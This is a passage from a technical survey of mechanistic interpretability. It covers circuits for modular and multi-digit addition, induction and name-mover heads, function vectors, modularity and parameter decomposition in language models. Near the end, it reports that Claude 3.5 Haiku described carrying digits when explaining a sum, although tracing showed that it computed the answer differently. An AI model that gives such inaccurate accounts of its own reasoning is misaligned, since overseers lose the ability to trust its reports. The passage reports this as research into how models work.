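Neither reason proves that networks store everything linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can use a vector's direction to store which symbol appeared and its length to store where in the sequence it appeared, so one direction isn't enough to separate the items. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such non-linear variable in a pretrained large language model, but a researcher who allows only linear mappings might not find one.

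Linear mappings can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear mapping to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a model continues with "is" or "are". The swaps worked, even though no competent model of English follows such a rule.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose an activation $g$ is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and no later layer uses it. Another activation, $n$, makes the verb plural when it is above zero. It is −0.5 for both subjects, so the model correctly predicts "is" for both. A rotated mapping replaces $g$ and $n$ with $g+n$ and $g-n$, apart from a change of scale:

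| Sentence | $g+n$ | $g-n$ | $n$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| The man, with $g+n$ from the woman | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The swap carries the gender difference into $n$, and the verb changes. The model contains a direction that distinguishes the subjects and another that affects the verb, but only the mapping connects them. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

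A false match is more dangerous when the algorithm is plausible. The same researchers looked for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations didn't find it, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping did. When they replaced the carry signal for 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the model's answer fell from 91 to 81, as the schoolbook method predicts. But removing the two directions that the mapping used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the supposed carry seemed to contribute little to the model's accuracy. They could also use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

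Models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal test isn't conclusive by itself. But the two results together make it unlikely that these directions hold the carry the model normally uses. Patching a carry is therefore weaker evidence than it looked in the example of the pupil doing sums. In that example, the experimenter replaced a number the pupil had written down, but here a trained mapping determined what was replaced.

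### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have shown that similar networks can run different algorithms for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which adds two angles by multiplying coordinates. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. Others placed the numbers on circles in the same way but used a different algorithm from there.

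An ordinary clock face illustrates the alternative. On it, 8 + 6 and 9 + 5 both come to 2, and the halfway point of each pair lies in the direction of 7. For 1 + 1, which is also 2, the halfway point is at 1, directly opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices, so the researchers named the method the pizza algorithm. A network can add two numbers by averaging their points on the clock face and determining which slices the average falls in.

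Averaging is easy for a transformer, and finding which slices a point is in requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can supply. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a network whose attention was fixed at a constant, and the clock algorithm in a network with standard attention.

The pizza algorithm has a weakness. If two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, their halfway point is the centre of the circle, which belongs to every slice. Its score for an answer $c$ therefore contains an extra factor:

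$$\text{clock:}\quad \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$\text{pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ is $2\pi k/59$ for a circle of frequency $k$. The extra factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and close to 0 when they are nearly opposite. Networks compensate for small factors by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with constant attention got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

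The formulas imply different things about the inside of the network even when both give the right sum. Zhong and colleagues worked out what each algorithm implied about the network's scores and measured it, rather than training a flexible mapping. When they isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. In this case, the evidence favours one description over another that gives the same answers.

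These two algorithms don't describe every network. Some ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### Competing accounts of the same networks

Researchers disagreed more directly about networks that multiply elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix $\rho$, multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$, and scores every possible answer $c$ by

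$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct combination. If the matrices are rotations of a circle, it is simply twice the clock algorithm's score, so this account extends the clock to other groups.

Stander, Yu and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), which studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects. On their account, the networks sort rearrangements into subsets called cosets, such as all the rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3. Doing rearrangement $b$ and then rearrangement $a$ moves object 1 to place 3 exactly when $b$ puts object 1 in the place whose contents $a$ moves to place 3. A network can check this without multiplying any matrices, and enough such checks identify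 the answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) brought the two accounts closer together in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They described structure in the networks that both accounts had missed, and proposed a stricter test of an explanation. An accurate explanation should help prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy, and the proof should take less computation than trying every input. Their own explanation produced useful guarantees for many of the networks, but not all, and they could get none from the earlier explanations alone. A mapping with a hidden lookup table would probably do badly on this test, because it would save little computation.

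Similarly, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, based on an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says, for example, that any number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. Each circle in a network likewise narrows down the answer, and several circles together leave one candidate. The two algorithms share this method, but they still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues measured, because one multiplies where the other averages.

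### Whether different networks learn the same thing

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues suspected in 2020 that it was largely true. If it is, explaining one network reduces the work of explaining the next.

Whether small networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Huang and colleagues extracted the same program from all ten of their networks for finding the most frequent letter, while Nanda and colleagues' five networks used the same method with different frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues called their evidence mixed for a similar reason, because their networks learned different circuits from the same family. Zhong and colleagues found that changing the attention mechanism could change the algorithm itself.

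The strongest form of universality, in which networks match circuit by circuit, is false even for networks that differ only in their random starting weights. A weaker form, in which networks learn algorithms of the same family, has good support on a few mathematical tasks. But the weaker form is always true if the algorithms are described vaguely enough. For example, every network that adds correctly fits the description "combines two numbers into their sum". A fair test has to fix the level of detail before comparing the networks. Even then, the earlier difficulty remains, because *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the mapping from one network to one simplified description isn't unique either.

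### Decompilers have the same problem

Reverse engineers of ordinary software don't recover a unique source either. A programmer can write the same repetition as a `for` loop or a `while` loop, and a compiler may turn both into identical instructions. Multiplying a whole number by 8 can likewise produce the same instruction as shifting its binary digits three places to the left. A decompiler has to pick one version, and it usually has to invent the variable names. Engineers can still use the result to find bugs and security holes, because they need to know what the program does and seldom need to know which kind of loop the programmer wrote.

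Different source programs can compile to the same binary, which is a good reason not to demand a single correct program from a neural network. But these programs nearly always agree about what the processor does at each step, because the processor's manual defines every instruction. Interpretations of a network may disagree about the steps themselves, as when one calls a neuron an OR gate and another calls it an AND gate.

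A closer parallel is an engineer who finds the number 65 in memory and doesn't know whether it is a quantity or the code for the letter A. To find out, the engineer has to look at the instructions that use it. It is a letter if they send it to the screen as text, and a quantity if they add it to a bank balance. Sutter and colleagues found a carry in Llama that looked right, but when they ran the equivalent check, they found that the model's arithmetic barely depended on it.

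## Whether circuits can be reused and isolated like software functions

A genealogy program might contain a function `mother(person)`. Other programmers can use it if they know its interface, which is that it takes a person and returns a person. Any part of the program can call it. Its author can rewrite the body without breaking anything else, as long as the interface stays the same. The program can also call the function on its own result, so `mother(mother("Ada Lovelace"))` returns her maternal grandmother. A circuit could have any of these properties without the others, so calling it a function makes four separate claims.

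### Completing repeated text

The circuit that most resembles a software function completes repeated text. Suppose a transformer reads the made-up words "dax wug fep dax", each of them one token. Since "wug" followed "dax" the first time, it is a good guess for what comes next. Two attention heads in different layers can work this out:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position before and copies across which token is there.
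2. At the last position, a head in a later layer uses the current token, "dax", as its query. It looks for a position whose *preceding* token was "dax".
3. It copies the token it finds there, "wug", which raises the logit for "wug".

| Position | Token | Added by the first head | Matches the query "dax"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dax | nothing | no |
| 2 | wug | came after dax | yes |
| 3 | fep | came after wug | no |
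| 4 | dax | came after fep | no |

The second head is an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. A head that had only stored common phrases would fail this test, so the definition requires a rule that works for any tokens.

The rule needs two layers because the search in step 2 depends on information from step 1. Olsson and colleagues checked this by changing the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous position's key. Ordinary one-layer models never show the sharp improvement in using earlier text that deeper models show early in training, but one-layer models with this change did. The researchers also removed heads from small models and found that, in those without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the improvement in prediction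 between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

They had no such ablations for their large models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) partly fills this gap by removing every induction head from three models and testing them on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way of doing the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

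Some induction heads do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copies random tokens also helps with translation. When a sentence appears in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word in the current one. Another head attends to earlier lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal, and puts about 65% of its attention in the right places. These heads resemble generic functions in software, such as a sorting function that can handle numbers or names as long as the caller specifies how to compare them. Earlier layers might supply representations in which an English word and its French translation match, and the head could then apply the same search it uses for copying. This is only a hypothesis, since Olsson and colleagues could not reverse engineer these heads.

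### Who gets the drink

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a larger circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes one component's effect on a chosen later component while holding the other heads at their original values. They found 26 attention heads, which do roughly the following:

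1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads do the same by another route.
2. At "to", a group called S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) collects this information and steers later heads away from "John".
3. Also at "to", name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Some of these steps have recognisable interfaces. A name mover, for example, takes a name as input and outputs the same name. When the researchers passed a name through the weights that a name mover uses for copying, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

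Patching also showed what the first step passes to the second. The researchers replaced the first step's output with output from sentences in which the repeated name was in a different position. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. The heads in the first step therefore pass on a location, which a programmer would call a pointer. The usual description of induction heads leaves out this use, in which the circuit uses the position of the earlier "John" instead of the word that followed it.

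A programmer can state which inputs a function accepts, but researchers have to discover which inputs a circuit handles. Huang and colleagues note that circuits are usually tied to particular templates and lengths of input, whereas one program covers all lengths. Wang and colleagues, who built their sentences from 15 templates, reasoned that repeating "Mary" should cause errors because the circuit avoids names that occur twice. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

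So `recipient(sentence)` would be a misleading name for this circuit, and `name_that_occurs_once(sentence)` would be closer. The researchers predicted the error, which supports their account, although they admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without it. They didn't fully understand the failure, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never came up in the original templates.

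### Reusing the name circuit for colours

If every task had its own circuit, a complete list of circuits would be no easier to understand than the network. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether models also use the name circuit for a different task in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Their prompts described three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one. GPT-2 small was poor at this, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium, after first finding the name circuit in that model too.

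The circuits for names and colours contain 32 heads between them and share 25, or 78%. Since GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer, but the step in between differs. For names, inhibition heads direct the movers away from the name to ignore, while for colours, three other heads direct them to the object the question is about. When the researchers stopped the final position from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give.

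GPT-2 Medium normally got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always chose one of the three colours. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. A fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, was mostly idle. The researchers forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colours:

| Heads corrected | Accuracy |
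|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The head that lowers scores | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The correction introduced no new mistakes. The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model, but it is a good test of the interface. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the name circuit. They respond to an inhibition signal in much the same way whether the words are names or colours.

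Not all tasks share these components. Merullo and colleagues note that the known circuit for choosing a number greater than a given one has essentially no heads in common with the name circuit in GPT-2 small. They also say they have no exact way to measure overlap. A head can do several jobs, so two tasks might use the same head for different purposes.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that heads selected on symbolic prompts also influenced answers to prompts in ordinary language. But both sets of prompts asked for a yes or no, so the shared heads may have handled only the form of the answer. The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't assume that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting. Lindsey and colleagues found addition features with many uses in a much larger model, so reuse isn't limited to GPT-2.

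### Vectors that select a task

A programmer can pass one software function to another as an argument. For example, `apply(opposite, "tall")` could return "short". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found something similar in language models. When a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" shows a model a task by example, a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* calls a function vector.

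To extract one, researchers first use patching to find the heads with the strongest effect on the task. They add up these heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt, usually after averaging over many prompts. Then they add the result to the residual stream of a new prompt with no examples, such as "tall:". *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), which computes a separate vector for each prompt, writes the two steps as

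$$v(p) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} a(p), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v(p)$$

where $p$ is the prompt with examples, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of heads, $a(p)$ the output of one head, $h$ the residual stream of the new prompt in some layer, and $\alpha$ a number that sets the strength. If the model now answers "short", the vector has started the task without the examples.

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors also work in ordinary text that doesn't resemble the original list of examples. To some extent, adding two vectors produces one that triggers a combination of their tasks. A function vector contains more than information about the possible outputs, because that information alone wasn't enough to rebuild it.

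A function vector is more like the name of a software function than its body. A function vector for antonyms can't contain the opposite of every adjective, so the rest of the network still has to supply an answer such as "short". *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to appear only at certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. It also reports that attempts to trigger tasks with function vectors failed in Google's Gemma 3 models.

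*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) identifies another difference from software. A software function has the same name wherever a program calls it. In the models this paper studied, the attention heads that most strongly cause the model to do a task are mostly not the ones whose representation of a concept stays stable when the format changes, for instance from an open question to multiple choice. The top 20 heads on each measure had almost none in common.

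### Clusters and masks

A circuit can be reused even if it isn't separate from the rest of the network. Olah considers such separation, or modularity, less important than readable variables, but without it researchers can't safely study or edit one circuit at a time.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), an early search for modules, Daniel Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links. They divided the neurons into groups and measured the share of each group's total connection strength that led outside it. A lower share means a more isolated module. Trained networks were often easier to divide this way than networks with the same weights shuffled, but the difference was one of degree. Graph clustering also can't reveal what the groups do.

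In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás and colleagues started from tasks instead. They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that kept some weights and set the rest to zero, so that the remaining network could do one part of the task. In one experiment, networks had to add two separate pairs of numbers. A programmer would write `add` once and call it twice, but the masks showed that the networks largely used different weights for the two additions, a duplication like that in the trained skull network. The networks were better at specialising than at reusing, as they tended to use different weights for different operations.

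In *Break It Down* (2023), Michael Lepori and colleagues added a removal test. They trained image and language models on tasks that combine two simpler ones, such as judging whether one shape is inside another and whether the two touch. They learned a mask that selected weights for one of the simpler tasks, then deleted those weights from the full model. Often the model lost that ability and kept the other. They needed this check because learning a mask is a kind of training and can produce a subnetwork that the original model never used. These older experiments are evidence that separable parts exist, but most of the networks were small and the researchers chose in advance how to divide the tasks.

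### Backups that take over

Removal tests can also mislead in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads from GPT-2 small at once, the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because other heads in the late layers had started copying the name. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads. Before the removal, four had behaved much like name movers, and the other four had done different things, including copying the wrong name.

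They suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely on any one of them. Dropout can't be the only cause, because in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a language model trained without it.

Some of this self-repair requires no backup mechanism. Before the final output, layer normalization rescales the residual stream. Suppose one head contributes 3 in one direction, everything else contributes 4 at right angles to it, and the rescaling divides by the total length, which is 5. Rescaling turns the 4 into 0.8. If an experimenter removes the head, the total length falls to 4 and the 4 becomes 1, though nothing else in the network has changed. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda estimated in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that rescaling can make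 up for as much as 30% of a removed head's direct effect.

Software engineers also build in backups, but they document which server takes over when another fails, and nobody has such a record for a neural network. The name circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance, which made it faithful by the usual measure. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model very differently, they found some for which the difference was almost as large as the circuit's entire performance. This showed that the full model had connections or backups that their account missed.

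### Splitting the weights into parts

Most circuit studies assume that a network's parts are units such as attention heads. Parameter decomposition is instead an attempt to find the parts by splitting the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two versions from that year. The first, by Dan Braun and colleagues, splits a whole network into components that add up to the original and trains them so that only a few are active on each example. The second, by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, needs less compute because it uses simpler components and learns to predict which ones each input needs.

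Each piece reads one direction of a layer's input and writes one direction of its output. A small matrix shows why there is a choice to make:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $W$ turns the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ into $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Splitting it by output gives one piece that calculates the sum and another that calculates the difference. Splitting it by input gives one piece that adds $x_1$ to both outputs and another that adds $x_2$ to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both pairs add up to $W$, but when $x_2$ is 0, the split by input needs only one piece, while the split by output still needs two. If the two inputs are rarely active together, parameter decomposition should therefore produce the split by input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that the weights alone don't determine which pieces a model uses,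 so the method has to run the model on data.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists several requirements for the pieces. They must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few as possible. For a given input, an experimenter must also be able to remove any combination of the unneeded pieces without changing the output, which is the requirement closest to isolation. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so the method has to count both as needed.

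In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For each input, this version searches for the removals that would do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them. It could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000. Processing a token required an average of 205 of these, or 2%. When the researchers allowed several times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed. This suggests that the method found a division already present in the network instead of cutting it into ever smaller pieces.

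The isolation was incomplete, however. With only the needed pieces left in, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. A brief search for damaging removals found some that changed the predictions moderately, but a search eight times as long found some that made them useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that even a correct decomposition might not survive every such attack. Still, a programmer would expect to safely delete any combination of functions that a run doesn't call.

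The boundaries they found also don't match the boundaries between attention heads. One piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together make several heads attend to recent tokens. If larger models are similar, the "previous-token head" in the account of induction may be only part of a mechanism that spans several heads.

A stricter test of isolation also makes circuits larger, so a small circuit can look neat partly because the test was lenient. For example, the model predicts the closing bracket in "< u , v >". If researchers remove everything else at once, 14 pieces are enough to predict it correctly, but that circuit fails completely under the most damaging removals. With the stricter test, even the model's weaker guess that the bracket might close straight after "u" took 162 pieces.

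The researchers also hand-edited one piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon. They changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked as intended, which would be unlikely if the piece were entangled with the rest of the model. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Researchers have so far applied the full method only to small models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* proposes a variant that needs less computation because it recovers only the mechanisms for a chosen set of inputs.

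### Calling a function on its own result

The program that finds Ada Lovelace's grandmother runs `mother` twice. The first call returns Annabella Milbanke, and the second returns Judith Noel. Both calls use the same code and the same stored list of mothers.

A transformer runs each layer once per token, in a fixed order. Suppose its facts about mothers are all in layer 8. When the model processes "the mother of the mother of Ada Lovelace", layer 8 can look up Ada's mother, Annabella. The model then needs Annabella's mother, but layer 8 has already run for that token. The model can find her only if a later layer has a second copy of the fact. A compiler sometimes copies a software function's body into every place that calls it, but it does this automatically, while a network has to learn the second copy from its training data.

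Even with enough copies, the number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence when each depends on the result of the one before. If each lookup took four layers, GPT-2 small could do three in a row. Some processes that look sequential, like the robot in the corridor, have a parallel solution with far fewer steps.

Boshi Wang and colleagues tested this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained transformers from scratch on invented facts and on two-step questions about most of those facts, leaving the rest to appear only on their own. After training far past the point of memorising the training answers, the networks could answer new two-step questions about facts that had appeared in other combinations. They failed on two-step questions built from the facts that had appeared only on their own, even though they could recall each of those facts.

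The researchers traced the successful answers through the layers. Earlier layers worked out the intermediate entity (Annabella, in the example above), and later layers looked up the second fact. Nothing in training favored storing a second copy of a fact in the later layers unless the fact had been the second step of some question. The networks did much better at comparing two entities, for example by age, even using facts they had seen only on their own. Comparison doesn't require a second copy because the same layers can look up both ages at once.

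This is strong evidence about whether a network can reuse a function on its own output, as in `mother(mother(x))`. The network learned a two-step procedure that generalized for some facts, but it had no single lookup function it could apply to any result. The evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial facts. A language model's training text mentions popular facts in many combinations, so the model could store several copies of those facts but not of obscure ones.

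Merullo and colleagues suspected a related problem in the colour task. The inhibition heads may run before the model has identified the object the question is about, so they lack the information needed to suppress the right colours. A second pass would let them use that information. Larger models might avoid the problem by having similar heads in later layers too.

A model can also apply the same layers to an intermediate result by writing that result out. If it first writes "Ada Lovelace's mother was Annabella Milbanke", those words become part of its input. When it processes the next tokens, layer 8 runs again, this time with "Annabella Milbanke" available from the start. The model then needs only one stored copy of each fact, and the number of steps depends on how much it writes instead of how many layers it has. However, the model has to put the intermediate result into words, so an error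 or an ambiguous name carries over into the next step.

Looped networks instead change the architecture by running the same block of layers several times before producing a token, much as a program runs a loop. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues proposed such a design in *Universal Transformers* (2018), and in 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Boshi Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between earlier and later layers improved their networks' answers on the facts the networks had seen only alone, which supports the group's explanation of the failure. But each pass still runs the whole block, so the network can't call one circuit by itself. It can only learn to make the other circuits' contributions small.

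The evidence for the four properties is therefore uneven:

| Property | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined interface | Name movers copy any name they attend to, and patching shows that earlier heads pass on a position | Repeating "Mary" misleads the name circuit, and function vectors work only at some tokens | Some circuits have one, but researchers must discover its limits by experiment |
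| Reuse by many callers | The name and colour tasks share 25 of 32 heads, and some induction heads also help with translation | Small networks added two pairs of numbers with largely separate weights | Real but not dependable |
| Isolation from the rest | An average token needs about 2% of the pieces in a small language model | Backup heads take over after a removal, and well-chosen removals of "unneeded" pieces ruin the predictions | Partial, and weaker under stricter tests |
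| Ability to be called again | Written-out steps and looped layers let a network use the same weights repeatedly | Within one pass, networks failed to combine facts they had only seen alone | Missing within a single pass of an ordinary transformer |

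## How much of a large language model can be read as algorithms

Addition is a good test case for reading large language models as algorithms. Every sum has one right answer, people know several procedures for finding it, and researchers can try all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Three groups have traced how language models add. One found a collection of rules of thumb, another found numbers arranged on a helix and combined by rotation, and the third found two calculations running in parallel.

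### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, concentrating on Llama 3 8B. They gave it problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough to be single tokens. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

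In each of these MLP layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, are enough for the model to answer correctly. Many respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several neurons each add a little to the logit for 158, and together they make it the model's answer.

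An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because other rules supported the same answers. The researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

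The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected mistakes where too few rules covered a problem. On the problems it got wrong, those neurons added slightly less to the logit of the right answer. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. The researchers concluded that language models add with neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of sums.

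### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a different conclusion from nearly the same models. They started with the way a model represents a number $a$ from 0 to 99, and found that its activations are close to

$$h_a \approx u\,a + \sum_{T} \left(v_T \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} + w_T \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

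where $u$, $v_T$ and $w_T$ are fixed vectors. The first term grows steadily with the number, and each of the others goes round a circle once every $T$ numbers. A steady rise combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. The circle with a period of 10 represents the last digit, and the one with a period of 2 represents whether the number is odd or even.

The researchers propose that the models add numbers by adding their angles, as the clock algorithm does in small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

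| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Angle of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" patched one number into a sum that contained another to test whether the model GPT-J represents numbers as a helix. Patching in the fitted helix had 86% of the effect of patching in the number's real activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arbitrary pattern.

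They then traced the procedure in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. They also replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas based on the helices, which preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

The evidence is weaker for the step that combines the two helices, because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines in the model. They also suggest that the clock algorithm may be one of several methods the models use together. So the circular representation is well supported, but the rotation is partly inferred from inputs and outputs.

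### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate an entry in a kind of lookup table, which leads to a feature for totals ending in 5.

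The last digit, 5, and the estimate of the total, 92, determine the answer together, though neither is enough by itself. Among the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, at 3 away, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. The model doesn't need to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 because the estimate already includes it.

A researcher who looked only for a carry could therefore miss how a model adds. However, *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work that found attention heads that route carries in models with about 7 billion parameters.

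When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced how the model computed the answer in this exchange and found the same two paths as before, so the description was like a code comment that doesn't match the code. In their account, a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to do arithmetic in whatever way reduces the loss, so the two need not match.

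### One table with many users

The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no plus sign. In a list of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model had to predict that the period ended at minute 45.

The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This shows that the model uses the entry for this task too, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Other features must first detect that the citation calls for addition, and the researchers don't yet understand how they do it.

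The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer 9, but other features detect that the expression isn't finished, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds hours, days and months with one mechanism. To find the month four months after November, for example, it would add 11 and 4 to get 15, then convert 15 to 3, for March. Llama apparently does ordinary base-10 addition and then converts the sum, whereas the small network that learned modular addition went round the circle in a single step. The study identified 28 neurons that write to the circular features this mechanism uses, but it covered only one model and three kinds of cycle.

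The reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence of a reusable software function than most circuits in smaller models. But the reused part is one entry in a table of digits, and the evidence that the model reuses the complete addition procedure comes from a few examples.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

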